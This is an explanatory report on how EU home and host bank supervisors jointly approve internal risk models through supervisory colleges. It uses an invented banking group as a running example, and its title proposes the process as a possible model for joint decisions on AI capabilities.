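# How home and host supervisors jointly approve cross-border banks' risk models, and what this offers for joint decisions on AI capabilities

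## Why a bank's risk model needs the approval of several countries

Banks in the European Union must finance part of their lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, so that losses fall on the owners before they reach depositors. Riskier lending requires more capital. A bank can measure the risk with percentages set by regulation or, if its supervisors permit, with its own statistical model, called an internal model. A banking group that wants to use an internal model in several member states files one application. The supervisors of the parent bank and of the subsidiaries concerned then have six months to agree on a single answer, called a joint decision.

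Since 2006, EU law has required authorities from different countries, with different interests, to examine the same risk model and agree in writing on whether it is good enough. Governments that wanted to decide together whether an AI model had reached a dangerous capability would face a comparable task, and bank supervisors have nearly two decades of experience with theirs.

### How a model changes the capital requirement

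The calculation starts from the bank's exposures, meaning the loans, securities and other positions on which it can lose money. The bank multiplies each exposure by a risk weight, a percentage that reflects how risky the exposure is, and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. Its capital must equal at least 8% of that sum. The figure goes back to the first accord of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes the international standards, which dates from 1988, as the Bundesbank explains in *Basel framework*. For a single loan the minimum is therefore:

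capital = 8% × risk weight × amount of the loan

For market risk, the risk that prices move against the positions a bank trades, the calculation runs in the reverse order. It produces a capital requirement first, which the bank multiplies by 12.5, the inverse of 8%, to get the amount it adds to its other risk-weighted assets. The European Banking Authority, the EU agency that drafts technical standards for bank supervision, uses this conversion in its guidance on the new market-risk rules (EBA (2026)).

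Under the standardised approach, regulation sets the risk weights. Two banks with the same kind of mortgages apply the same weight, however carefully each has chosen its borrowers. With an internal model for loans, a bank uses its own records to estimate how likely a borrower is to default and, in many cases, how much the bank would lose if that happened. A formula in the regulation converts these estimates into a risk weight.

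The Basel Committee allowed this because it wanted to tie capital requirements more closely to actual risks and to reward banks for measuring those risks better, according to the *History of the Basel Committee* published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee. The reward is a lower capital requirement, and a bank gets it whether its risk estimate is low because its borrowers are good or because its model understates the risk. Capital is an expensive way to fund a loan, since shareholders bear losses first and expect a higher return for doing so, so a bank always has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Supervisors guard against this by deciding whether the bank may use its model.

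### An invented banking group

Suppose a parent bank in country A owns one subsidiary in country B and another in country C. The subsidiary in B holds €10 billion of mortgages. The group has built an internal model and wants to use it for these loans. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| | Standardised approach | Internal model |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages in B | €10 billion | €10 billion |
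| Risk weight | 35% | 15% |
| Risk-weighted assets | €3.5 billion | €1.5 billion |
| Capital at 8% | €280 million | €120 million |

The model lowers the subsidiary's requirement by €160 million. The group could move that money to the parent, pay it to shareholders or lend against it. If the subsidiary kept the full €280 million, the modelled weight would let it hold about €23 billion of such mortgages instead of €10 billion.

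If the mortgages lost 2% of their value, or €200 million, a subsidiary that held exactly the standardised minimum would have €80 million of capital left. One that held exactly the modelled minimum would have lost all its capital, and its debts would exceed its assets by €80 million. A loss of that size should be very rare if the 15% was right, but it might not be if the model had missed something about country B.

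This example leaves out several requirements that the Basel standards have added since the financial crisis of 2007–09, according to the BIS. The standards now include capital buffers above the minimum and a leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights and could be the tighter limit for a subsidiary that held only low-weight mortgages. They also include an output floor, which limits how far a bank can reduce its requirement by using models. In many cases, these additions reduce the gain from a model without eliminating it.

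The same €10 billion enters two calculations. The subsidiary is a company under B's law and must meet its own capital requirement. The group must also meet one for all its business, including the mortgages in B. If the authorities in A and B decided separately, A might accept the model and B refuse it. The loans would then carry a weight of 15% in the group's calculation and 35% in the subsidiary's, and the group would have to maintain both. A third authority, in C, might accept the model on its own conditions, which would add to the possible combinations.

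The authority in A is the home supervisor, which EU law calls the consolidating supervisor. It oversees the whole group, deals with the people who designed the model, and can compare how the model performs across countries. It wants a consistent measure of risk for the group and needs to know whether losses in B or C could make the parent fail.

The authorities in B and C are host supervisors. The one in B knows the local housing market and how long a bank there must wait before a court lets it sell a defaulted borrower's home. A model the group fitted mainly to loans in A might get both wrong. The host also has more to lose from an error, because deposits in a subsidiary fall under the guarantee scheme of the country where it is incorporated, and the households and firms that depend on it for credit are mostly there too. To B's supervisor, the application looks like a request to accept less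 capital in the local subsidiary so that the group can use €160 million elsewhere.

Both supervisors have interests that could bias their judgment. The host has some reason to ask for too much capital, because extra capital in the subsidiary protects B while the group and its shareholders carry most of the cost. The home supervisor may care about the competitiveness of a large domestic bank. Neither can settle the matter alone, because each has only part of the relevant knowledge.

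### Subsidiaries and branches

Country B's authority has a say only because the group lends there through a subsidiary. The Basel Committee's *Principles for the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1983) define a subsidiary as a legally independent institution wholly or majority owned by a foreign bank. A branch has no separate legal status and is part of the parent bank.

A branch cannot be solvent or insolvent apart from its parent, so the Committee gave the home authority primary responsibility for supervising its solvency. It made the solvency of a subsidiary a joint responsibility. The host supervises the subsidiary as a separate company, and the home authority considers it as part of the group, because nobody can judge a parent's solvency without counting its foreign establishments and no parent can be indifferent to what happens to them. The Committee gave the host the primary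 role in supervising liquidity, the ability to pay debts as they fall due, for both branches and subsidiaries.

If the group in the example had made its €10 billion of loans through a branch, there would be no separate capital requirement in B, and B's supervisor would have no vote on the model. Under the provisions that EU Monitor reproduces, B's supervisor could still ask for the branch to count as "significant", for instance because the branch held more than 2% of B's deposits. The home and host supervisors would then have two months to agree on whether it was significant, and if they didn't, the host would decide. That status would let the host receive information and take part in discussions, but not in the decision on the model.

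### From the Concordat to the Capital Requirements Regulation

International cooperation on these questions began after Bankhaus Herstatt collapsed in West Germany in 1974. At the end of that year, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set up what became the Basel Committee. In September 1975, the committee first addressed who should supervise a bank's foreign business. Its *Report on the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1975), known as the Concordat, offered guidelines for cooperation between national authorities. The principles that replaced it in 1983 mainly added consolidated supervision, the idea that an authority cannot be satisfied that a bank is sound until it has examined the bank's business worldwide. These principles were recommendations, and members undertook only to work towards them with the means they had.

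At that time supervisors had no models to approve, because the 1988 accord used fixed weights. In January 1996 the Committee let banks use internal models for the first time, but only for market risk. These were value-at-risk models, which estimate how much a portfolio could lose over a short period at a given level of probability. Basel II, the revised framework of June 2004, let banks use their own models for credit risk and operational risk too. A bank active in ten countries could now need ten approvals for its approach to measuring risk. The BIS describes this as a challenge for supervisors worldwide that the 1996 amendment had already raised on a smaller scale. The Committee responded with guidance on information sharing and cooperation.

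The EU went further and wrote a procedure into law. Under Article 129(2) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/48/EC* (2006), a banking group applied only to its home supervisor, which had to forward the complete application to the other authorities without delay. The supervisors then had to do everything within their power to reach a joint decision within six months. If they did not, the home supervisor decided alone after taking the others' views and reservations into account, and the hosts had to apply its decision. In the invented group, if B's supervisor had insisted on 35% while the home supervisor accepted 15%, B's supervisor would have had to apply the home supervisor's decision after six months. The directive did not provide an EU body that could hear B's dispute.

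Two years later the financial crisis showed how much any country, including a host, could have at stake in a bank's capital. Member states used public funds to recapitalise their banks, and between 2008 and 2012 the European Commission approved €5 trillion of aid to the financial sector, mostly guarantees and recapitalisations, according to the European Court of Auditors' *European banking supervision taking shape* (2014). In October 2008 the Commission proposed to require a supervisory college, a standing group of home and host supervisors, for every cross-border bank. An earlier version of the plan had relied on non-binding mediation between supervisors, which most of those the Commission consulted found unsatisfactory, though for different reasons.

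A 2009 directive made colleges of supervisors a legal requirement. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors, an advisory body of national authorities, was to write guidelines so that colleges would apply the rules consistently, according to the directive's recitals (reproduced by Lexploria).

That committee had little power of its own. It issued non-binding guidelines and took part in some colleges voluntarily. The EBA, which replaced it on 1 January 2011, had the right to attend every college and to mediate when supervisors disagreed. It could also draft technical standards that became binding once the Commission adopted them. Daily supervision stayed with the national authorities, as the European Court of Auditors noted.

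Article 20 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013), then took over the model procedure. Much of the wording is the same as in 2006, including the single application, the six-month deadline and the home supervisor's power to decide if the authorities do not agree. One important change was that the procedure now applied directly in every member state, whereas each state had to write the directive into its own law. The other was that an authority that disagreed could now refer the matter to the EBA before the six months ran out.

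### One vote in place of many

The Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), which started work in November 2014, changed which supervisors take part in joint approvals by making the European Central Bank (ECB) the direct supervisor of the largest banks in the euro area and in other member states that choose to join. On 1 January 2023, the ECB directly supervised 111 banks, which held 82% of the banking assets in the participating countries, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023). National authorities supervise the smaller banks under the ECB's oversight.

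A large group whose parent and subsidiaries are all in participating countries needs no joint decision, because the ECB is both home and host supervisor. The ECB's Supervisory Board, which includes the national supervisors, prepares a draft, and its Governing Council adopts it under a non-objection procedure. ECB (2021) also describes this procedure for drafts that come back after an administrative review. Local knowledge still informs the decision, because the teams that supervise each large bank combine ECB staff with staff of the national authorities. An official from B may well work on the file, but the decision no longer requires the agreement of B's authority.

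A joint decision is still necessary when a group has banks both inside and outside the SSM. In 2023 the Commission counted 21 national authorities inside the system and six EU authorities outside it (Czechia, Denmark, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Sweden). If countries A and B in the example participate and C does not, the ECB acts for both A and B and has to agree with the authority in C. If A, the parent's country, is outside the system and both subsidiaries are large banks inside it, A's national authority leads and the ECB is the host. Even within the euro area, small cross-border groups that the ECB leaves to national authorities would in principle still need an agreement between those authorities. EU law, as reproduced by EU Monitor, also requires the ECB to conclude a memorandum of understanding with the authorities of non-participating states on how they will cooperate.

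The detailed rules in the Official Journal of the European Union (2016) limit the decision to the home supervisor and the authorities whose local subsidiaries join the application. If the group asks to use the mortgage model only in A and B, the authority in C has no vote, even though the group has a subsidiary there. A supervisor from outside the EU never has a vote, but the home supervisor may invite it to contribute if the bank operates in its country and intends to use the model there.

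### Which models still need permission

A consultation paper from the EBA (2014) listed four kinds of model that needed a joint decision. Since the latest reform, only three do. A 2024 regulation replaced every method for operational risk, including the one that used banks' own models, with a single standardised calculation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2338* (2025) then removed operational risk from the rules on joint decisions.

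| Type of risk | What can go wrong | Permission in the Capital Requirements Regulation | Joint decision now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | A borrower does not repay | Articles 143(1) and 151(9) | Yes |
| Counterparty credit risk | The other party to a derivative or similar contract defaults before settling it | Article 283 | Yes |
| Market risk | Prices move against the bank's trading positions | Article 325az, or the former Article 363 under the old rules | Yes |
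| Operational risk | Processes or systems fail, or someone makes an error or commits fraud | Formerly Article 312(2) | No |

A bank that already has permission to use a model must go back to the supervisors before it makes a material change to the model or extends it to new business. The authorities affected by the change then follow the same joint procedure. The supervisors of A and B could therefore review the mortgage model in the example several times.

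New market risk rules, which bankers call the FRTB after the Basel Committee's Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, start to apply in the EU on 1 January 2027. According to the Council of the EU's copy of the Commission's June 2026 act, the Commission had already delayed the rules twice, by a year each time, because other major jurisdictions were not introducing them, and the law did not allow it to delay them again. The act keeps the 2027 start date but, according to *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, softens the rules' effect for the first three years, provided that neither the Parliament nor the Council objects.

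The main relief is a multiplier for banks whose requirement would rise under the new rules. Such a bank may multiply the new requirement by the ratio of the old one to the new one, which brings it back to the old level. If the old calculation gives €100 million and the new one €130 million, the bank continues to hold €100 million. To use the multiplier, it must keep running the old calculation, including any old internal model. According to the EBA, existing model permissions expire automatically unless the bank qualifies for the multiplier and notifies its supervisor that it wants to keep using the old model for that purpose. The relief ends on 31 December 2029.

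It is unclear how many banks will apply to use models under the new rules, and the EBA has suspended its collection of comparison data on models until it knows how many banks adopt them. Bautzer (2026) reported in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* that, by October, the June relief had done little to encourage the use of models in Europe. Permanent changes are still being prepared. According to Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, the Commission will probably leave out a discount on the standardised approach, while dealers want a new parameter that gives credit for diversification across asset classes. Both points affect how many banks will apply, because a bank has little reason to seek permission for a model unless the standardised approach would cost it noticeably more.

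## How a supervisory college is set up and how well it works

The supervisors who receive a bank's application to use a credit-risk or market-risk model usually know each other already, because they sit in the same supervisory college. The college exists even if the bank never applies to use a model. Its members exchange figures on the banking group, assess the group's risks every year and agree on its capital and liquidity requirements. By the time an application arrives, they should have settled who receives which documents and how to keep the bank's data secret.

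Article 116 of the Capital Requirements Directive requires the home supervisor of a group with subsidiaries in other countries to set up and chair a supervisory college. Article 51 requires a bank's home authority to do the same if the bank has significant branches in other member states and Article 116 does not apply. The European Commission set out the details in two regulations adopted in April 2025. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/791* (2025) determines who takes part and what they must tell each other, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/790* (2025) sets out the steps and the forms to use. Both entered into force on 28 August 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025), a legal news site.

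The EBA's *Supervisory Convergence 2025* (2026), an annual report on how far supervisors' practices have converged across the EU, lists 47 colleges. Two of them, for Bank of China and Citibank Europe, cover groups from outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Of the other 45 groups, 33 are based in the euro area and 12 in Sweden, Czechia, Denmark, Liechtenstein, Hungary or Norway. They range from BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank to Triodos, a small Dutch bank, and Bausparkasse Wüstenrot, an Austrian building society.

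### Mapping the group

The home supervisor starts by listing the group's banks, branches and other financial companies, inside and outside the EU. This list, called the mapping, shows the country and the responsible authorities for each entry. It also shows which banks in the EU are exempt from meeting capital rules on their own.

It also records how important each part of the group is to the country where it operates and to the group. The home supervisor judges a subsidiary's importance to its country by its size relative to the local market, whether it holds more than 2% of the country's deposits, how its closure would affect payments and liquidity there, and whether the authorities have classified it as systemically important. The threshold for importance to the group is 1% of the group's total assets and off-balance-sheet items (commitments such as guarantees and undrawn credit lines).

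The two measures can give different results. A subsidiary that makes up 0.5% of a large group may hold a tenth of a small country's deposits. Its failure would be a national problem for the host country but a minor loss for the group, so the home supervisor might give it little attention unless the host supervisor pressed for more.

The home supervisor sends a draft of the mapping to the authorities that could become members and gives them a deadline for comments. It must consider their views and send them the final version. It then repeats the mapping at least once a year, or sooner if the group's structure changes significantly.

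Suppose the invented group from the previous section has €200 billion of assets and off-balance-sheet items. Besides its subsidiaries in B and C, it has branches in two more member states, D and E, and operations in two countries outside the EU, F and G. The mapping would lead to these places in the college:

| Part of the group | Size | Share of group | Place of its supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
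| Subsidiary in B | €12 billion | 6% | Member |
| Subsidiary in C | €1 billion | 0.5% | Member |
| Significant branch in D | €3 billion | 1.5% | Member |
| Other branch in E | €0.6 billion | 0.3% | Observer, if the home supervisor proposes it and no member objects |
| Subsidiary in F, outside the EU | €4 billion | 2% | Observer, if F's confidentiality rules are adequate |
| Branch in G, outside the EU | €0.8 billion | 0.4% | Observer, if the home supervisor proposes it, no member objects and G's confidentiality rules are adequate |

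The supervisor of every EU subsidiary has a right to a seat, so C's supervisor is a member even though the subsidiary there is small. For countries outside the EU, the subsidiary's size affects whether the home supervisor must invite the local authority. If the subsidiary in F shrank below €2 billion, or 1% of the group, the home supervisor could still invite F's authority but would no longer have to.

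### Members, observers and the confidentiality test

The college's members are the supervisors of the EU subsidiaries and significant branches, the EBA, and any national central bank that helps supervise those businesses but is not the responsible authority. The home supervisor invites each of them in writing and sets a deadline. An authority becomes a member if it accepts or has not objected by the deadline, so a slow reply cannot delay the college.

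The home supervisor must also invite observers, including the group-level resolution authority, which would restructure or wind up the group if it failed, and the lead supervisor of the separate anti-money-laundering college. If the group also has large insurance or investment businesses and a different authority coordinates their supervision, the home supervisor must invite that authority too.

The home supervisor may also invite optional observers, including supervisors of smaller branches and consumer protection authorities. It tells the members whom it wants to invite and on what terms, and any member can object in writing with full reasons. The home supervisor must then discuss the objection with that member, and with the EBA and the other members as appropriate. It can send the invitations only when every member has agreed or stayed silent, so a single host can keep an observer out.

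The European Commission requires that a third-country supervisor also be bound by professional secrecy rules at least equivalent to the EU's. The home supervisor gives its opinion on whether the rules are equivalent, and the members have until a deadline to dispute it. B's supervisor might object, for example, because it fears that a ministry in F could obtain its inspection reports on the bank in B. The home supervisor would then have to seek an agreement with B's supervisor, but the procedure has no rule for what happens if they still disagree.

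The test covers the law that applies to the authority, so a supervisor with good rules but a poor record of keeping secrets could pass it. As another safeguard, colleges limit what observers see. The home supervisor can invite them only for the agenda items that concern their work, and it passes on only information relevant to their tasks. The members agree on these terms before the observer joins.

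### The written arrangement

Next, the college needs a written coordination and cooperation arrangement. The home supervisor drafts it on a common template and asks the members for their views. It must take them into account and, if necessary, explain why it has not adopted them. The EBA reviews, comments on and signs the arrangements of the colleges it monitors closely.

An arrangement has to cover at least sixteen points. Several describe the banking group's structure, the college's members and observers, and any smaller groups into which the college divides its work. Others cover what information the members exchange, how often, over which secure channels and how it is protected. The arrangement must also set terms for delegating tasks, communicating with the bank, acting in an emergency and dealing with an authority's departure.

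The arrangement also has to describe what counts as an "event of adverse material effect", meaning one that seriously worsens the risk profile of the group or one of its parts. In the invented group, the members might choose a loss above a certain amount in any subsidiary, or a sharp fall in B's house prices. If they agreed on this beforehand, B's supervisor would know when it had to alert the others and what to send them. The members can test the arrangement with a simulation exercise but do not have to.

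Deadlines for exchanging papers are among the most useful terms in a college's written arrangement. The European Commission requires supervisors to exchange papers "well in advance" of a meeting but does not specify how many days, so each college has to set its own deadlines. A host supervisor that receives a long risk assessment the evening before a meeting has no time to show it to its specialists, whatever its voting rights.

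Authorities outside the EU often rely on similar documents, called memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding. In the EU, the directive and the regulations require authorities to exchange information, even if their written arrangement is poor. A good arrangement adds detail that makes this duty easier to carry out.

### The college's year

A college under Article 116 must meet at least once a year unless all members agree to a different frequency. The home supervisor sets the objectives, proposes the agenda and decides whether to meet in person or online. It also decides which authorities attend, considering how relevant the topics are to each. Members can propose other topics, and if the home supervisor leaves one out, it must explain why if they ask. Each authority should send someone who can commit it, as far as possible, to the planned decisions. The home supervisor may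 also invite representatives of the bank.

Most information also passes through the home supervisor. Hosts send it what they know, and it forwards this to the other members. Before leaving a member out because it thinks the information is irrelevant to them, the home supervisor must consult that member and describe the key points. The member then has to judge from this description whether it needs the full document.

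At least once a year, the members exchange figures meant to reveal problems early. They agree on the list in advance and calculate the figures from data that banks already report. The figures must cover capital and leverage, liquidity, asset quality, funding, profitability and concentration (whether a bank depends too heavily on a few borrowers or sectors). The home supervisor adds the figures for the parent and the whole group and sends the complete set to the members who help assess the group's risks.

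These figures feed into the group risk assessment and then into a joint decision on capital and liquidity requirements. After that decision, the members plan the coming year's examinations. Each sends its contribution to the home supervisor, which drafts a programme, asks for written comments and circulates the final version. The programme states what each authority will inspect, when and for how long, and what they will do together. The college updates it at least annually.

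The members must also consider whether one authority could do a task for another. For instance, the supervisor in B might inspect a computer system that the subsidiaries in B and C share, so that C's supervisor does not have to. Such agreements are voluntary, but if the members discuss one and fail to agree, the home supervisor must inform the EBA.

The college also has duties after an internal model is approved. Suppose B's supervisor finds a material deficiency in the mortgage model. It must immediately send the other authorities concerned its assessment of the effect and of the bank's plan to repair the model, and say whether it intends to withdraw or restrict the permission, or to ask for more capital. Withdrawing or restricting the permission requires a joint decision by the home supervisor and the supervisors of the affected banks that use the model. Asking for more capital does not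 reopen the permission, because the college deals with extra capital in its joint decision on capital requirements.

Supervisors also tell each other about minor changes to a model, which do not need a new joint decision. The bank first judges whether a change is minor. If B's supervisor thinks the bank has called a major change minor, it can raise this with the home supervisor, which must pass the concern on to the other authorities involved. Without this check, a bank could avoid a new review by changing a model in many steps and calling each one minor.

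A college under Article 51 works in much the same way but has less to decide, because branches have no separate capital requirements. It has the same kind of mapping and written arrangement, and the supervisors of significant branches are members. The home authority must organise regular cooperation through meetings or other activities, but it does not have to hold a meeting every year.

### What the 2025 rules changed

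Colleges already had mappings, written arrangements and observers under the two 2016 regulations that the new ones replaced. The Commission rewrote those rules mainly because the directive had changed. For example, investment firms had moved to a separate law, and the rules had to cover new types of college.

One new type of college is for an EU group whose foreign subsidiaries are all outside the EU. The home supervisor must invite the authorities of every country where the group has a subsidiary, however small, if they pass the confidentiality test. These authorities all join as observers, without a vote.

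EU law can require a large banking group from outside the EU to place its EU banks under a parent company in the EU, and supervisors may let it have two such parents. The group then has two colleges. In another change, the supervisor in charge of each college now observes the other, which reduces the risk that both miss a problem affecting both halves of the group's EU business.

The Commission also responded to weaknesses the EBA had found while monitoring colleges. Members were not exchanging early-warning figures regularly enough, and their cooperation with resolution and anti-money-laundering authorities needed strengthening. Under the new rules, members must agree on the figures in advance, and the group-level resolution authority and the lead anti-money-laundering supervisor become observers. Updated templates are meant to make information exchange more predictable. The home supervisor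 may also hold meetings online, a practice from the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Colleges for branches of non-EU banks

None of these colleges was designed for a non-EU bank that operates in several member states mainly through branches. The presence of such branches in the EU was growing, but national law governed most aspects of them until a 2024 directive introduced common minimum rules. The directive also requires colleges for foreign groups with class 1 branches, the more strictly regulated of two classes. The EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on cooperation and colleges of supervisors* (2026) describes how these colleges would work.

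The group has no home supervisor in the EU, so the lead authority is the supervisor in the member state with the group's largest branch by booked assets. The other members are the supervisors of the remaining class 1 branches and those of the group's EU subsidiaries that do not already belong to an Article 116 college. The directive does not specify whether the EBA should be a member, but the EBA included itself to monitor how the colleges function. The foreign parent's supervisor may be an observer if its confidentiality rules are adequate.

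The EBA kept these colleges simpler than the existing ones. They have no smaller working groups, and the lead authority has to update the mapping only every three years unless the group's presence in the EU changes significantly. An authority invited to observe can decline if it gives reasons. If no college is necessary, the supervisors still need a written arrangement for exchanging information, according to a press release of 8 January (EBA, 2026). The EBA has submitted the draft to the Commission for endorsement, after which the Parliament and the Council can examine it.

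The lead authority has a weaker position than an ordinary home supervisor because it does not supervise the parent, which may hold most of the group's capital and make its main decisions outside the EU. The college can gather information on the group's EU business, but it depends on a foreign observer for information on the rest.

### What earlier evaluations found

Colleges do much of their work in confidence, so most evidence on how they perform comes from public auditors and the supervisors themselves. The European Court of Auditors examined them in 2014 as part of a wider audit of the EBA and the Commission. It found that colleges had helped supervisors align their methods only to a limited extent, and that they spent too much time discussing procedures instead of risks. It also judged that the EBA had too few resources for its mandate in its first years.

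Some of this may have happened because colleges had been compulsory for only a few years, and their members had to write arrangements and agree on timetables before they could do much else. Even so, a college can follow every procedural rule while its members learn little about the bank.

The Basel Committee has looked at colleges worldwide, including many that have no shared legal basis. It set up a working group on colleges in 2009, issued its current principles for effective colleges in 2014 and published progress reports in 2015 and 2017. The principles are recommendations and cannot override national secrecy laws. The Committee picked out three difficulties from its 2015 report for closer study: sharing information, assessing risks together and preparing for crises. It surveyed home and host supervisors about them for its *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective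 supervisory colleges* (2017).

Supervisors reported clear progress since 2015 and generally considered the amount and relevance of the information shared appropriate. Home supervisors tended to "strongly agree" with favourable statements about information sharing, while hosts tended to "agree". Hosts also wanted to understand better why a home supervisor would admit them to a college. Outside the EU, a banking group may have a small core college and a larger "universal" one, and core members receive much more information.

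The authorities giving these answers were rating colleges that they run or attend, so they had a reason to be generous. The differences between home and host supervisors' answers are probably more informative than the overall level of satisfaction, since both groups were describing the same kind of cooperation.

Legal limits were one obstacle to sharing information. Most countries' laws allowed supervisors to share it, but some confidential material still could not go to a college. The Basel Committee described some of the constraints as "real or perceived", which suggests that supervisors sometimes withheld material because they were unsure of the law. They also hesitated when another authority did not explain why it wanted something. Vague requests caused delays, but how an authority organised its handling of requests appeared to make no difference.

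Staff time was another difficulty, especially for home supervisors, who had to plan the meetings, prepare material and often run separate crisis management groups for the same bank. The Committee recommended that hosts help plan meetings, which would lighten this load and give hosts more influence on the agenda.

The survey also showed that home and host supervisors expected different things from each other. Hosts wanted more detail about the whole group and could not always tell whether their contributions had affected the common risk assessment. Most believed they had useful information about crisis preparation, yet most described their contribution to those discussions as limited or non-existent. Those who attended once every two years or less were less satisfied. Irregular attendance may have made them less engaged, but they may equally have stayed away because they found the meetings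 unhelpful.

To narrow these gaps, the Committee suggested that home supervisors tell each host where they most need its input and later show how that input changed the assessment. It also advised members to share important problems as soon as practical instead of waiting for the next meeting.

### What the EBA observed in 2025

The EBA has more direct evidence, because its staff attend college meetings and read the documents. At the end of 2023 it tried to make its assessments more systematic with qualitative performance indicators. These covered how well members cooperated, how good the meetings and resulting documents were, and how joint decisions were planned. The EBA used the results to help choose the colleges it would follow closely from 2024 to 2026.

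In 2025 it followed six colleges, about one in eight of those on its list, and attended nine of their meetings. Five meetings dealt with the group's risks and three with its recovery plan, which sets out how a bank would restore its finances after a severe loss. Only one was about joint decisions on capital and liquidity, and none was listed as being about the approval of an internal model. Five of the nine meetings took place online, two in person and two in a mixed format.

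The EBA chose the six colleges to get a mixture of large and small groups, different business models, and home supervisors inside and outside the SSM. It also favoured new types of college and those where it expected room for improvement, so the average college may work somewhat better than these six. On the other hand, supervisors knew that the EBA was watching, which could have made them prepare more carefully than usual.

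The EBA rated cooperation in the six colleges as good overall. Members generally exchanged information and could consider warning signs such as a decline in the quality of a bank's loans. Most colleges invited the bank to present its business and answer members' questions. Meetings were well organised and left enough time for discussion. Home supervisors circulated timetables for joint decisions in good time, and the risk assessments and supporting documents were generally complete, clear and well reasoned.

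The EBA criticised uneven participation in some colleges, where the home supervisor was the main source of information and critical questions while hosts were less active. It considers it natural for the home supervisor to lead, given its mandate, but noted that earlier surveys had also found that hosts could participate more. The rules partly encourage this imbalance by having the home supervisor set the agenda, draft most documents and forward the information.

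When a college reviews an internal model, it matters a great deal which supervisors ask questions. In the invented group, B's supervisor is most likely to notice that the mortgage model fits A's market better than B's. If it does not challenge the home supervisor's assessment, the college may never discuss the error.

In some cases members received documents only shortly before the meeting, which made such challenges harder. The overall timetables had gone out on time, but the EBA still called for faster sharing of information. Hosts could know months ahead when a decision was due and still have too little time to study the material.

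Discussions also tended to cover the banking group one subsidiary at a time. That gives each host a chance to speak, but it can hide a risk that several subsidiaries share. If three subsidiaries had each lent €500 million to the same property developer, each loan might look manageable locally while the group could lose €1.5 billion. The EBA wanted colleges to spend more time on risks that cut across the group.

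Some colleges agreed on parts of their joint decisions mainly in writing, with little discussion of the proposed capital and liquidity figures in meetings. This can be efficient if the authorities have already talked and nobody disagrees. But it also makes it easy for a host with few staff to accept the home supervisor's figures without examining them. The final document may look equally thorough in both cases.

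The EBA found useful practices in some colleges outside its sample. Members told each other about on-site inspections as they took place, and home supervisors invited the other members to meetings with the bank during the year. A host supervisor that attends these meetings can learn how the group's managers think about risk without waiting for the annual summary.

Compared with the auditors' findings from 2014, these results suggest that colleges handle their procedures better and spend more of their time on the bank's risks. The comparison is rough, because the auditors and the EBA used different methods and the EBA was assessing a system that it helps to run. The finding that hosts have a limited role is more robust, because hosts described it themselves in the Basel Committee's survey and EBA staff observed it in 2025.

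How far the results apply to model approvals is less certain. The same authorities are often involved, and the home supervisor also leads the process. But a decision on a model usually involves fewer authorities, and they work through a technical application to a deadline. A smaller group with a specific question might have a livelier debate, but it might also defer more to the home supervisor, whose staff usually know the model best.

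### How an outsider can recognise a working college

An outsider cannot learn much from the existence of a college, a signed arrangement or a yearly meeting, since the law requires all three in most cases. A lack of formal disputes is also hard to interpret. No authority asked the EBA to mediate in 2025, which could mean that supervisors resolved their differences or that hosts did not press their objections.

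The EBA publishes its criticisms without attaching them to named colleges, so the public cannot rate an individual one. An auditor or a parliamentary committee with access to the files could do better by checking for the weaknesses that the EBA and the Basel Committee found:

| What to check | In a working college | In a college that exists mainly on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Dates on the papers | Hosts had time to consult their own specialists | Papers arrived just before the meeting |
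| Minutes | Hosts questioned the home supervisor's assessment of the group | The home supervisor asked nearly all the questions |
| Attendance | The same people came regularly and could commit their authorities | Hosts often stayed away or sent people who could only take notes |
| Examination programme | Authorities inspected some parts of the bank together | The programme was a collection of separate national plans |
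| Contact between meetings | Supervisors shared inspection findings as they arose | Members heard from each other mainly once a year |
| Draft and final decisions | Hosts' comments changed figures or reasoning, or received a written answer | Drafts passed without comment year after year |

The drafts are probably the best evidence of whether a host influenced the result. One unchanged draft proves little, since the home supervisor may have consulted everyone by phone before writing it. But if the drafts never change over several years and there is no record of earlier discussions, the hosts are probably just signing the home supervisor's decisions.

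## From application to joint decision

Suppose the parent and both subsidiaries in the invented group apply to use the mortgage model. The authorities in A, B and C then have to agree on it.

The European Parliament and Council set only the six-month limit and the outline of the procedure in Article 20 of the Capital Requirements Regulation. The detailed steps are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/100* (2016), which the Commission amended in 2025 without changing the steps or their deadlines.

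### Checking that the application is complete

The group applies only to the home supervisor, so it does not have to prepare a separate file for each country, and all the supervisors judge the same documents. The home supervisor must forward the application to the hosts without undue delay and within 10 days.

This limit was introduced because, according to the EBA (2014), some home supervisors had forwarded applications late, or only after telling the bank whether its application was complete. Ten years later, a respondent to a consultation asked for more flexibility in complicated cases with many authorities. The EBA refused in *Draft Implementing Technical Standards on amending Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/100* (2025), because at this stage the home supervisor only forwards the documents and does not have to assess them.

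All the authorities then have six weeks from the day the home supervisor received the application to check whether it is complete. An application is complete if it contains all the information they need to judge it. They are not supposed to judge the model itself yet, but the two tasks can be hard to separate. Suppose the file contains only six years of default records from B. If the bank has older records and left them out, B's supervisor can call the application incomplete. If the bank has no older records, the application is complete, and the short history is a weakness for the supervisors to consider later.

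If any authority finds something missing, the home supervisor must tell the bank what to add, even if only B's supervisor objects and those of A and C are satisfied. A respondent in 2014 wanted the authorities to discuss their findings before anyone informed the bank, even if this meant the check took seven weeks. The EBA let the authorities decide whether they needed such a discussion.

If a host does not reply within the six weeks, the other supervisors may assume that it considers the application complete. The EBA saw this as protecting the home supervisor from late replies. A host that stays silent loses relatively little, because it can still ask the bank for more information at any time.

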